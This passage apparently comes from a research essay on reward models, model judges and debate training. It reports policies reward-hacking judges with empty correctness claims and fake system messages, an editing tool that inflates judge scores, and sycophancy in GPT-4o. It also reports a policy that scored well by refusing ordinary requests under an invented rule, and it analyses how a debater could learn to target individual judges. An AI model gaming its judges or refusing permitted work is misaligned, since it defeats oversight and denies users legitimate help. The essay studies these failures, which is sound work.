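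The same model did lose some accuracy on new people in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users write their own prompts and then choose between two answers. It scored 80.3% on the 19 users in its training data and 78.1% on 19 others. This was probably because the second group's comparisons were harder to predict, not because the model recognized the first group by their prompts. An off-the-shelf reward model, which Xu and colleagues had not trained on either group, had an even larger gap, scoring 80.3% on the first group and 76.9% on the second.

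### What do reward models memorize?

Averages over groups of people can hide a reward model's dependence on particular comparisons. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this dependence with counterfactual memorization. For each comparison, they took the probability that a reward model gives to the answer the labeler really chose, and worked out

memorization = average probability when the comparison is in the training data − average probability when it isn't

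If models give the chosen answer a probability of 95% after training on a comparison and 60% without training on it, the comparison's memorization is 0.35. If the second figure is 94%, memorization is only 0.01, because the models could have predicted the choice without having seen it.

Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the score by training the reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, because an exact measurement would require retraining it many times for every comparison. Each labeler's comparisons were all included in 20 subsets and all left out of the other five. Because they removed all of a labeler's comparisons together, the score for one comparison includes what the model learned from that labeler's other choices. They also trained for three passes through the data, although one pass would have given the best accuracy on new comparisons, so their reward models probably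 memorized more than a developer's would.

The datasets were PRISM and an English-language part of *Community Alignment* with about 770 people. In both, the labelers wrote most or all of the prompts and then judged the answers. Verhoeven and colleagues fitted a second model to predict how much each comparison was memorized from features of the answers and facts about the labeler, and estimated how much each type of information contributed to the prediction.

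In *Community Alignment*, facts about the labeler were the second most important type of information, after how strongly people tended to favor the chosen answer. Most of that importance came from one group, people with no education beyond secondary school. The reward models predicted this group's choices much worse when the comparisons were missing from training, even though the models were never given anyone's education level.

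Verhoeven and colleagues found that the less educated labelers did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but did differ in when they joined. Zhang and colleagues collected comparisons in two waves, the first in April and May 2025 and the second in September and October. Almost all of the less educated labelers came from the second wave, which was designed to include more such people. Verhoeven and colleagues concluded that the reward models had memorized this trait through the labelers' prompts and preferences.

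There is reason to doubt that the models had learned to recognize the second wave as a group. When one person's comparisons were missing from the training data, roughly 80% of the other people from that wave, about 80 labelers, were still in it. If the models had learned to recognize people from the second wave and predict their shared tastes, that should have helped them predict the missing person's choices too, but their predictions for missing people were poor. It seems more likely that the models memorized particular people's habits or individual choices. Some of those choices may have been close to random, and a model can fit a random choice only by memorizing it.

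In the paper, memorization also varied more among one person's comparisons than between people, which supports this interpretation. The estimates are rough because each comparison was missing from only five training runs. The analysis also finds associations without establishing causes. A smaller rerun on PRISM with a reward model three times the size gave similar results, so the patterns there don't seem to depend on using a very small model.

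In PRISM, facts about the labeler mattered only modestly, scoring 0.06 on the researchers' measure of importance, compared with 0.19 in *Community Alignment*. The most important factor in PRISM, at 0.45, was which chatbot had written the answers. The reward models learned to favor some chatbots without seeing their names, presumably from their writing style. In *Community Alignment*, one chatbot wrote all the answers, so this factor was absent.

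### Why writing gives people away

A labeler's choice is the thing a reward model has to predict, so the model can't use that choice as a clue to who is choosing. It has only the text. If it doesn't know the labeler, its best prediction is an average over everyone who might be choosing, weighted by how likely the text makes each of them:

P(A preferred, given the text) = sum over labelers of P(this labeler, given the text) × P(this labeler prefers A)

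In the earlier example, Anna, Boris and Carla each have a 73% chance of preferring an answer with statistics to a plain one, and Dev has a 27% chance. If the text contains no clue about who the labeler is and all four are equally likely, the reward model predicts a 62% chance that the answer with statistics wins. Now suppose that Dev writes the prompts for 70% of the comparisons on medical topics and the other three write the rest. For a medical prompt, the prediction becomes 0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 27%, or about 41%, so the reward model now predicts that the plain answer will win. It has begun to treat Dev's comparisons differently without having Dev's name, although 30% of the medical comparisons come from the other labelers.

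The formula helps explain why the studies disagree. In Geva and colleagues' datasets, people wrote the questions and often the wrong answers, so the text contained many clues to who wrote it. In the datasets that Deng and colleagues used, labelers wrote none of the text. InstructGPT is close to that case, because its labelers wrote only about a fifth of the prompts used to train the reward model and OpenAI's customers wrote the rest. PRISM, *Community Alignment* and Chatbot Arena fall in between, because people wrote prompts but not answers. The weak results for people in PRISM and Chatbot Arena suggest that prompts alone may reveal little about who wrote them.

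A model could still recognize labelers who write nothing if they get different kinds of work. If a company sends all its medical prompts to one doctor, a medical topic identifies that doctor. Assigning prompts at random removes this clue, but not the clues in what labelers write.

The distinction between writing and choosing comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. Geva and colleagues used questions with correct answers and BERT, now a very old model, while the reward-model studies used questions of preference and newer models. None of these studies had the same people write prompts in one condition and only choose in another. Writing alone also doesn't always make people easy to recognize, since MNLI's writers were hard to recognize when hundreds of them shared the work. A more capable model might need fewer clues than BERT did.

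In Anthropic's 2022 project (Bai et al.), a few crowdworkers supplied most of the data, and they wrote their own side of the conversations before choosing between the model's replies. These same two conditions made it easy for BERT to recognize labelers. The project's split-half check couldn't show whether the reward model had also learned to recognize them, because the same people appeared in both halves.

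A debate judge who only names the winner writes none of the debate's text, just as the labelers in Deng and colleagues' datasets wrote none of the text they labeled. A judge who types questions to the debaters is more like the crowdworkers who wrote CommonsenseQA. In a pool of four such judges, each would write about a quarter of the judges' questions.

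## Do a rater's quirks pass into the policy trained on its verdicts?

If a reward model learns Dev's taste for stories, users will notice only if the policy trained on its scores starts telling stories. This requires the reward model to score stories higher and the policy to tell one occasionally. Reinforcement learning makes a behavior more common only after the policy has produced it and earned a reward, so a debater that never told stories would never be rewarded for them.

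### InstructGPT's new labelers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's held-out labelers, who produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did. The researchers concluded that InstructGPT wasn't simply overfitting to its training labelers. This fits with another of their results, that reward models lost little accuracy when predicting the preferences of held-out labelers.

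This test with new labelers could detect a large failure but easily miss a small quirk. InstructGPT followed instructions so much better than GPT-3 that OpenAI's labelers preferred its largest version 85% of the time (±3 points), a lead of about 1.7 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If 0.2 of that lead came from a taste that only the training labelers had, new labelers would still prefer InstructGPT 82% of the time, which is within the margin of error. But between two answers of equal quality, the same 0.2 would raise the win rate from 50% to 55%. Self-play debates are closer to the equal-quality case because the two sides are equally skilled.

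The choice of baseline could also have hidden some tastes. The researchers compared the two groups of labelers using win rates against a version of GPT-3 trained on example answers that the training labelers had written. If those labelers liked a certain style and also wrote in it, the style could appear in both models' answers and its effect on the win rates could cancel out. OpenAI called the experiment preliminary and said more work was needed on requests where people disagree about the right behavior.

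### Taste and noise in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained policies on the preferences of 16 crowdworkers, then tried to reproduce the results with model annotators. The 16 were those who agreed most often with the researchers, out of 34 screened. As the policies earned higher scores from the reward model, their win rate with human judges rose and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimization.

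A simulation with a single GPT-4 annotator showed no such fall. The fall appeared when the researchers used 13 annotators, built from three models with different prompts, and reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random. Two of the 13 were instructed to prefer long or short answers.

A follow-up experiment showed that most of the over-optimization came from the random reversals, not from differences in annotators' tastes. Win rates kept rising with all 13 annotators and no reversals. There seemed to be some over-optimization with one GPT-4 annotator and reversals, though it was strongest with all 13 annotators and reversals. Because the reversals are random, they don't reflect any annotator's taste. They presumably just make the reward model less accurate, and the policy then exploits the errors.

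The single-annotator simulation may also have made the training look more successful than it was. The same GPT-4 annotator supplied the training data and judged the results, so a policy that had learned its quirks would have kept scoring well. Human judgments suggest that some of the improvement was real. People preferred this policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 50% of the time, compared with 44% before the training and 55% for a policy trained on human preferences.

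Length is the clearest example in *AlpacaFarm* of a preference passing from people to a policy. The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning on their preferences, the model's average answer had grown from 278 characters to 683. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but some was false. When asked who made Berlin, the original model answered that the German people did, while the trained policy gave a long history in which Otto von Bismarck was the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues couldn't tell whether training had made the answers more accurate.

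Like those crowdworkers, the model annotators favored length, choosing the longer answer 64% of the time. Pooled feedback had a similar effect on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

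These cases show policies learning tastes that many raters share. To find out whether one rater's quirks also pass into a policy, researchers need to know exactly what those quirks are. This is much easier with a model judge, which they can test on hundreds of examples with known answers.

### Which loophole does a policy find first?

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a model judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, and describes reward hacking as training that keeps raising the bias part. But a judge can have many biases, and a policy may exploit only some of them.

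Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's loopholes a policy would exploit first. They trained a small language model on math problems with whole-number answers. A model judge compared each response with the correct answer, and its verdict was the only reward. The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless response that such judges sometimes accept, including stray symbols, bare claims to be correct and imitations of system messages. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, determined whether each response was really correct.

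Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted an example of each pattern across 471 problems. They also sampled 4,000 responses from the policy to see how often it produced each one. Multiplying these rates gives what they call the pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it should earn at each step of training:

exposure = responses per step × rate of producing the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts it

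The policy wrote 256 responses per step. Before one run, 1.40% of its responses merely asserted that the answer was correct in the form of an explanation, and the judge accepted 90% of such responses. The policy imitated system messages slightly more often, in 1.87% of responses, but the judge accepted only 30% of those. The exposures were therefore

- empty explanations: 256 × 0.0140 × 0.90 ≈ 3.2 rewards per step
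- imitation system messages: 256 × 0.0187 × 0.30 ≈ 1.4 rewards per step

The policy exploited the empty explanations first, starting at step 60. In another run with the same judge, the policy produced a different pattern more than three times as often as empty explanations, so it exploited that pattern first, even though the judge accepted it only 61% of the time.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test responses that used it, were wrong and still got the judge's approval rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. The policy had received between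 234 and 804 rewards for the pattern by the time exploitation began. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited.

The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs, and the predictions based on exposure were right about the pattern in nine. The evidence is narrower than these counts suggest, because the 12 main runs with exploitation began from only three starting policies. The judge's acceptance rate alone was also a good predictor. For a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, the exploited pattern would have the higher acceptance rate about 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure.

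The policy's own habits mattered so much partly because the researchers had changed them. Before that, it produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too rarely for any to take hold in the 300 steps of a run. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with the worthless patterns. In six of the later runs, they replaced only 3% to 3.8%. Three control runs with the most vulnerable judge and no planted patterns showed no exploitation. A judge can have a serious weakness that never affects the policy because the policy rarely produces the responses that would exploit it.

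### How much is each reward worth?

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The training algorithm scores each response relative to a group of eight responses to the same problem. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems, so an accepted exploit scored well above its group's average. They accepted about two-thirds of responses to easy problems, so the same exploit scored less than half as much there.

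This means that a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. In the one run where exposure picked the wrong pattern, the judge accepted the predicted winner 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of everything else. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a refined score, in which a is the judge's acceptance rate for the pattern and q is its acceptance rate for the policy's responses overall:

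rate of producing the pattern × (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For the empty explanations, a was 90% and q was about 22%, so each one was worth about 1.6. Dev's taste for stories creates a much weaker incentive. If a debater wins 73% of debates before Dev with a story and 50% with a plain argument, each story is worth only 0.46. It would take between three and four stories to match the incentive from one empty explanation.

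One person's verdicts would also be slow to supply enough rewards. Irving and Askell expected about a thousand judgments from each person. Over that many debates, a debater that told stories to Dev 2% of the time would win only about 15 with those stories, far fewer than the 234 to 804 rewards that the exploits needed. If it already told stories 30% of the time, it would win about 219. These figures are rough, because a larger model or a different training method could need more or fewer rewards. But they suggest a human judge's rarer tastes could go undiscovered unless a reward model learned them and applied them to many more debates.

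In six of the runs, the policy later began to exploit another pattern, and in each case the judge accepted the new pattern more often than the first. Once most responses contain the first exploit, it no longer gives a response an advantage over the others, and only a pattern the judge accepts more often can spread. A policy can therefore start with whatever it already tends to do and move toward the pattern its judge accepts most often, as long as it still produces that pattern occasionally. In one run, the policy had stopped producing the pattern that the judge accepted more often, and the first exploit remained.

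### Do different judges have the same weaknesses?

The acceptance rates that Lyu and colleagues measured varied greatly between judges, as the table shows for two of the patterns.

| Judge | Stray symbol | Opening phrase with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85% | 3% |
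| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.4% or less | 0.4% or less |

Even closely related judges could differ in how easily they were exploited. R1-Distill-Verifier, a version of the DeepSeek model with extra training in checking answers, judged the policy's ordinary answers more accurately (98% compared with 93%) but accepted these worthless ones much more often. Both judges were used to train the same three starting policies on hard problems. All three learned to exploit R1-Distill-Verifier and only one learned to exploit the DeepSeek model, so the difference must have come from the judges.

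Judges also differ in subtler preferences about style. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, built a program called BITE that repeatedly edits an answer to raise a model judge's score. It chooses from eight kinds of edit, such as adding emojis or making the tone more cheerful, and learns from the scores which edits work on that judge. With only 25 attempts per answer, it typically raised the score by one or two points on a nine-point scale.

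The researchers estimated how 18 features of style affected each of five judges' scores. Nearly all the judges favored longer answers and italics, but some of their other preferences were opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave lower ones. Edited answers that fooled one judge usually failed to fool another. Yang and colleagues concluded that each judge has its own profile of weaknesses. BITE is an editing program, so these results show that such a program can quickly find one judge's preferences, but they don't show that a policy would find the same ones during training.

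If exploits usually work on only one judge, a second judge should expose them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking this way, by comparing the training judge's scores during training with those of a stronger judge from another model family. It looks for a widening gap because a constant difference in harshness between the judges wouldn't make the gap grow. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three judges from different families and counts a requirement as met only if all three agree that it is.

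But some exploits work on judges the policy has never encountered. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges and had the large model score the policies' outputs.

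Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges came to get nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the large judge eventually fell. They had learned weaknesses that the large judge didn't share. Policies trained with the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored well with both their own judge and the large one. The researchers read one highly successful policy's answers and found that it was refusing ordinary requests, inventing a rule that forbade them and praising its own refusal. The large judge still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this trick. A test that looked for a widening gap between the two judges' scores would have missed the problem.

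The same policy did well when GPT-4.1, which had played no part in its training, judged its answers. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of a Gemini model about 90% of the time. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the policy scored only 39%, while another policy, trained from the same Llama model with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86%. Policies that Liu and colleagues trained from two other models did worse on the benchmark.

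Some of this success probably came from how the small reasoning judges were trained, which was by copying the large judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that step, the resulting policies no longer did well with the large judge, even though one of the new judges agreed with it almost as often as before. The copying can't explain the success with GPT-4.1 so directly, but OpenAI built both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share some weaknesses. Yang and colleagues likewise suspect that models trained on another model's output pick up its preferences.

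The two studies also searched for different things. BITE made small changes to a good answer while trying to keep its meaning, so its success depended on each judge's finer preferences. Liu and colleagues' policies trained for up to 1,200 steps and could stop answering the question altogether. Their scores from the large judge rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly, apparently because the policies had found a more powerful trick. Longer training may therefore uncover weaknesses that many judges share, as well as one judge's quirks. None of these policies faced an opponent who could point out the trick to the judge.

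If several judges took turns, a policy would probably first find the weakness that was rewarded most often. Suppose four judges each decide a quarter of the cases, and all of them accept one worthless pattern 40% of the time. A second pattern fools one judge 90% of the time and the others never, so its average acceptance rate is 22.5%. If the policy produces both patterns equally often, exploiting the shared weakness earns nearly twice as many rewards. But if the policy could tell when the vulnerable judge was deciding, it could use the second pattern only then and succeed 90% of the time.

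## When would a debater gain by treating judges differently, and what would it have to notice?

A debater that can recognize its judges should win at least as often as one that can't, since it can always argue the same way before everyone. Its advantage depends on how much the judges' tastes conflict and how reliably it can tell who is judging.

### The value of recognizing a judge

Suppose judge j decides a share p_j of the debates, and a debater that argues in style a wins before that judge with probability w_j(a). The opponent's play stays the same throughout. If the debater has to use one style for everyone, the best it can do is

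best single style = max over a of [ sum over j of p_j × w_j(a) ]

A debater that always knows who is judging can pick the best style for each judge:

perfect recognition = sum over j of [ p_j × max over a of w_j(a) ]

The value of recognition is how much more often a debater wins by using the best style for each judge than by using the best single style for all of them. It is zero if the same style works best before every judge, even if some judges are much harder to win over than others. For example, if evidence wins 80% of debates before Anna and 55% before Dev, and moral appeals win less often than evidence before each of them, the debater gains nothing by knowing which of them is judging.

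In this version of the earlier example, the four judges have new tastes, and each decides a quarter of the debates. When Anna, Boris or Carla judges, a debater has a 60% chance of winning with evidence and a 45% chance with a moral appeal. When Dev judges, the chances are 40% with evidence and 70% with a moral appeal.

| Strategy | Anna, Boris and Carla | Dev | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use evidence | 60% | 40% | 55% |
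| Always use moral appeals | 45% | 70% | 51.25% |
| Use the best style for each judge | 60% | 70% | 62.5% |

A debater that uses one style for every judge does best with evidence. If it could always recognize the judge, it would gain 7.5 percentage points. The whole gain comes from the quarter of debates that Dev judges, where switching to moral appeals adds 30 points.

### How weak can a cue be?

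A debater without names or IDs will rarely be certain who is judging. Let q be the probability that it's Dev, given everything the debater can observe. Evidence wins with probability 0.60 − 0.20q, and a moral appeal wins with probability 0.45 + 0.25q. The two are equal when q is 1/3. If q is higher, the debater should switch to moral appeals, even though the judge may be more likely to be one of the other three.

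With no cue, q is 1/4 and evidence is the better choice. But suppose 60% of Dev's debates are on medical topics, compared with 20% of the other judges' debates. In 100 debates, Dev judges 25, of which 15 are medical, and the others judge 75, of which 15 are medical. A medical topic therefore raises the probability that Dev is judging from 1/4 to 1/2. If the debater uses moral appeals in the 30 medical debates, it wins 57.5% of them, compared with 50% if it used evidence. In the other 70 debates, it uses evidence and wins 57.1%. Its overall win rate is 57.25%, so this rather poor cue provides 30% of the gain that perfect recognition would.

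More generally, let h be the share of Dev's debates in which a cue appears and f the share of the other judges' debates. Using moral appeals whenever the cue appears changes the overall win rate by

0.075h − 0.1125f

The debater gains 30 points in Dev's quarter of the debates and loses 15 in the other three quarters. Acting on a cue therefore helps on net only if the cue is more than 1.5 times as common in Dev's debates as in the others. A cue that appears in 30% of Dev's debates and 25% of the others is too weak, because it is only 1.2 times as common. But weak cues can be enough in combination. If two unrelated cues are each 1.3 times as common in Dev's debates, the two together are 1.69 times as common.

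The threshold depends on the judges' tastes. In the earlier example with statistics and stories, the debater lost as much by using the wrong style with any one of the other three judges as it gained by using the right style with Dev. A cue would therefore be useful only if it were more than three times as common in Dev's debates as in the other judges' debates.

### How training could find the link

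Policy-gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, make the words of an argument more likely if the argument earned more reward than expected and less likely if it earned less. They adjust the probability of those words given the text that came before them, so anything in that text can come to influence the model's style, even if the model has no intention of identifying its judge.

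In the example, moral appeals win more often than evidence does on medical questions and less often on all others. Over many debates, the updates make the debater use moral appeals more on medical questions and less on the rest.

These updates partly work against each other because they change the same weights. Suppose a debater has only two adjustable numbers, one for its general tendency to use moral appeals and one for an extra tendency to use them on medical questions. It starts by using moral appeals 10% of the time on every topic. If it follows the average policy-gradient update, moral appeals at first become rarer everywhere, because they lose more often overall. On medical questions, their share dips to about 9% before it starts to rise. By then, it has fallen to about 7% on other topics. Early in training, this debater would look as if it were only fitting the pool's average taste.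 A large model might separate the topics sooner.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward training can produce this kind of switching. Small language models were trained on puzzle games in which a key normally opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The key also fails 20% of the time on an ordinary lock, so one failure doesn't show whether the lock has changed. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the probability that it has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The hammer is the better choice when that probability is above about 44%.

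Before reinforcement learning, the models favored the hammer over the key 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the probabilities. After Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues rewarded them only for getting out of the room, the figures were 10% and 77%. The models had shifted toward the tool more likely to work, and a debater would need to do the same with a cue that only hints that Dev is judging. But the models had already learned from millions of example games how likely the lock was to have changed, whereas a debater would have to learn from its own wins and losses what a medical topic implies about who is judging.

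When the example games rarely showed the hammer, however, most training runs learned to switch tools for either all nine of the puzzle's test rules or none of them. If the hammer was too rare, training made it even rarer. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could use the base model to predict a run's odds of learning to switch. Their algorithm learns nothing from a group of attempts at the same problem if all of them succeed or all fail, so the odds depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. A run had an even chance of learning to switch with about 35 such groups, a one-in-ten chance with 10, and a nine-in-ten chance with 80.

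A debater would probably need many more encounters than that. In the puzzle, the key never opened a changed lock, so a success with the hammer was a clear signal. On a medical question, evidence also wins half the time, so a win with a moral appeal is a weaker signal. If the debater uses moral appeals in 10% of debates, it would need roughly 200 of them on medical questions for the 7.5-point advantage to be twice the typical error due to luck. If it could recognize Dev perfectly, the advantage would be 30 points and about 12 moral appeals would be enough. A debater can gain from targeting judges with a weak cue, but it will take much longer to learn how to use that cue. The exploits that Lyu and colleagues studied took off after 234 to 804 rewards, a number similar to or larger than the 200 appeals estimated here.

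The debater also needs to be able to produce the style a judge favors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a small model trained against judges with known biases. In one setting, the model exploited a judge's bias toward one format much less than it exploited the other biases. In a test of how reliably it could produce each pattern, it produced the format in only 66% of 300 attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the others.

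### What could give a judge away?

If the developers assign judges to topics by specialty, the debater can use the topic as a cue to who is judging before it writes anything. But it can't distinguish a judge's taste from a fact about the subject. If moral appeals won on medical questions, the debater would learn to use them there, whether they won because Dev likes them or because medical questions raise more moral issues.

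**Questions that judges wrote.** People can be recognized from short requests. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) collected 20 ChatGPT prompts from each of 1,034 users, with half of the prompts shorter than about 100 characters. They trained classifiers to match new prompts to these users, and the best one was right 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

Much of this recognition probably came from what people asked about and the phrases they reused. A classifier based on word choice alone reached 63.0% accuracy, while one based on ten measures of style, such as word length and punctuation, reached 24.9%. When Patel and colleagues had another model completely reword the prompts, the best classifier's accuracy fell to 42.9%, still far above chance.

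Patel and colleagues gave their classifiers the users' identities during training, whereas a reward model learns only from people's choices and may fail to pick up information about the writer that is present in the prompt. This could explain why models in the reward-model studies did little or no worse on new people, even when those people had written the prompts. A debater that learns only from verdicts could miss that information too.

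Judges may also write during the debate. In the human debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters could see the judge's comments and current probability for each answer. One judge might always ask for quotations, while another might jump to 90% after a single speech. A debater can use these cues in its later speeches, but not in its opening argument unless the judge writes something first.

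A debater might recognize a judge it never encountered in training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICML in 2020. The reviews had never been public. From a single review, with no list of candidates and no web access, the model named the reviewer 55% of the time. It also named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

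This ability depends on having seen a lot of the person's writing before. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right about fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all. A debater could therefore recognize a judge who is a well-published scientist from their first comment, and the scientist's public writing might also reveal what kinds of argument they favor. It would recognize a contractor who has published nothing only through repeated encounters.

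A comment can also show what kind of argument a judge favors without showing who the judge is. If a judge writes "But is that fair to the patients?", a debater can reasonably try a moral appeal even if it has never met that judge, so this tactic doesn't require a persistent judge pool.

If judges work at different times, a debater could guess which one it faces from a date or a mention of recent events in its input. The judges' preferences may also change over time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) notes that labelers' choices might depend on the day of the week or the month, which the reward model isn't given. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works out in theory how a systematic shift in a rater's state could affect the reward model and then change how often the policy chooses one answer over another. If nothing in the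 input indicates the time, training can only move the debater toward the preferences of recent judges.

Earlier verdicts would be a stronger cue. Suppose each judge decides several debates in a row, and the debater can see the result of the previous one. If it won that debate with a moral appeal, the probability that Dev is judging rises from 25% to 34%, just over the threshold for using a moral appeal again.

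### Recognizing four annotators

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a small group of judges would be recognizable. It uses two datasets in which the same four people judged pairs of sentences and explained their decisions. In one, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the other, they scored how close two questions were in meaning.

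Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the annotator from one decision and its explanation, then tested it on sentence pairs it hadn't seen. It was right 56.5% of the time on the first dataset, compared with 25% for guessing, and 87.5% on the second. It reached 56.5% only after they removed much of the information about the sentences themselves. A version that kept this information was right only 41.9% of the time, because explanations of the same pair resemble each other whoever writes them.

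The annotators had visible habits. In the first dataset, one wrote the longest explanations, and another most often used "I" and words such as "might". In the second, one annotator gave low scores 59.2% of the time and another gave high scores 79.2% of the time, which probably made them easier to distinguish. A judge's leniency doesn't help a debater win, but it can help the debater identify the judge and then exploit another preference it has learned to associate with that judge.

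In the first dataset, the classifier recognized one annotator's explanations 60% of the time and mistook 20% of the others' explanations for that person's, the same rates as for the medical cue. If Dev were that annotator, a single explanation would raise the debater's win rate from 55% to about 57%. For the most recognizable annotator, the rates were 66% and 11%, which would raise the win rate to nearly 59%.

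Several explanations from the same person are much more informative. Suppose the classifier names the same annotator three times in a row. If its errors are independent and spread evenly over the other three people, each wrong name has a probability of 14.5%, and the chance that the repeated name is correct is

0.565³ / (0.565³ + 3 × 0.145³) ≈ 95%

However, three matching names would occur only about 19% of the time. The errors also weren't spread evenly across annotators, so with each annotator's actual error rate, the result ranges from 89% to 98%, depending on which annotator the classifier predicts.

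The assumption of independence seems reasonable for explanations of different sentence pairs. If it holds, three classifications should identify the annotator about 67% of the time on the first dataset and 97% on the second, including cases where the classifications disagree. When Chen and colleagues averaged three explanations before classifying them, they got 68.4% and 96.4%. Averaging 50 explanations raised accuracy on the first dataset to 96.4%. A judge's comments within one debate concern the same question, so each would probably add less new information than an explanation of a different sentence pair.

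The researchers labeled each of the classifier's training examples with the person who wrote it, an advantage a debater in training wouldn't have. Chen and colleagues also found that it can be hard for one model to imitate several people distinctly. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate all four annotators, with an ID showing whom to imitate each time, and measured how confidently another classifier recognized the intended person in groups of the model's outputs. On the first dataset, the classifier's confidence was 0.31, where chance is 0.25, so the shared model had mostly blended the four people together. Confidence was 0.85 when they trained a separate add-on for each annotator.

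On the second dataset, where the annotators differed more, the shared Qwen model reached 0.80. A shared Llama model blended the annotators together on both datasets. A debater is also one model shared across all its judges, so it may fail to treat them differently even when the cues are good. But these experiments rewarded imitation rather than winning, and used models with only three or four billion parameters.

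### Encounters per judge

The size of the pool determines how much a debater can learn about each judge. If 20,000 debates are split equally, each judge decides 2,000 in a pool of 10 and 20 in a pool of 1,000. Luck typically moves a win rate by about 11 percentage points over 20 debates, but by about one point over 2,000. A debater that uses moral appeals 10% of the time would try them about 200 times with each judge in the small pool and twice with each judge in the large one.

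A larger pool also makes each judge less likely to decide a given debate. Suppose Dev is one of 10 equally frequent judges and the other nine all prefer evidence. The medical cue now raises the probability of Dev from 10% to 25%, which is below the threshold of 1/3, so the debater should ignore it. Even recognizing Dev every time would add only three percentage points to the debater's chance of winning.

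Pool size matters less if many judges share Dev's taste. If 250 of the 1,000 judges do, together they decide 5,000 debates, and the value of recognizing them is again 7.5 points. The debater would then need to notice cues to the shared taste rather than to individual judges, and what it learned would carry over to new judges with that taste.

The *PromptPrint* results suggest that having few examples per person is a bigger obstacle to identifying who wrote a prompt than having many people to choose from. With 20 prompts from each user, a classifier based on word choice matched 76.9% of prompts to the right user in a group of 100 and 62.3% in the full group of 1,034. With only five prompts each, it matched 55.0% and 38.7%.

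Repeating the same material can also give a model enough encounters to learn from. In experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, one run in ten learned to switch tools when the models saw 400 problems once, and all ten did when the models saw the same problems eight times. Human judges are unlikely to decide the same debate eight times, but a model judge or reward model can score as many versions of it as the developers' budget allows.

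In the puzzle experiments, models could also apply what they had learned to cases where they had never tried it. In one run, a model never used the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during reinforcement learning. Its probability of switching to that tool on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from the other rules to try another tool after a failure. A debater might likewise learn from the whole pool's verdicts to look for each judge's tastes in that judge's comments. Having only twenty debates per judge would then not prevent this, since the debater wouldn't need to learn about each judge separately.

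### When a reward model replaces the judges

The discussion so far assumes that each judge's own verdict is the reward. If the developers instead fit a reward model to everyone's verdicts without recording who gave them, the incentive to target individual judges can disappear. Siththaranjan and colleagues call a labeler's identity "hidden context" because it affects the verdicts but isn't given to the reward model. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

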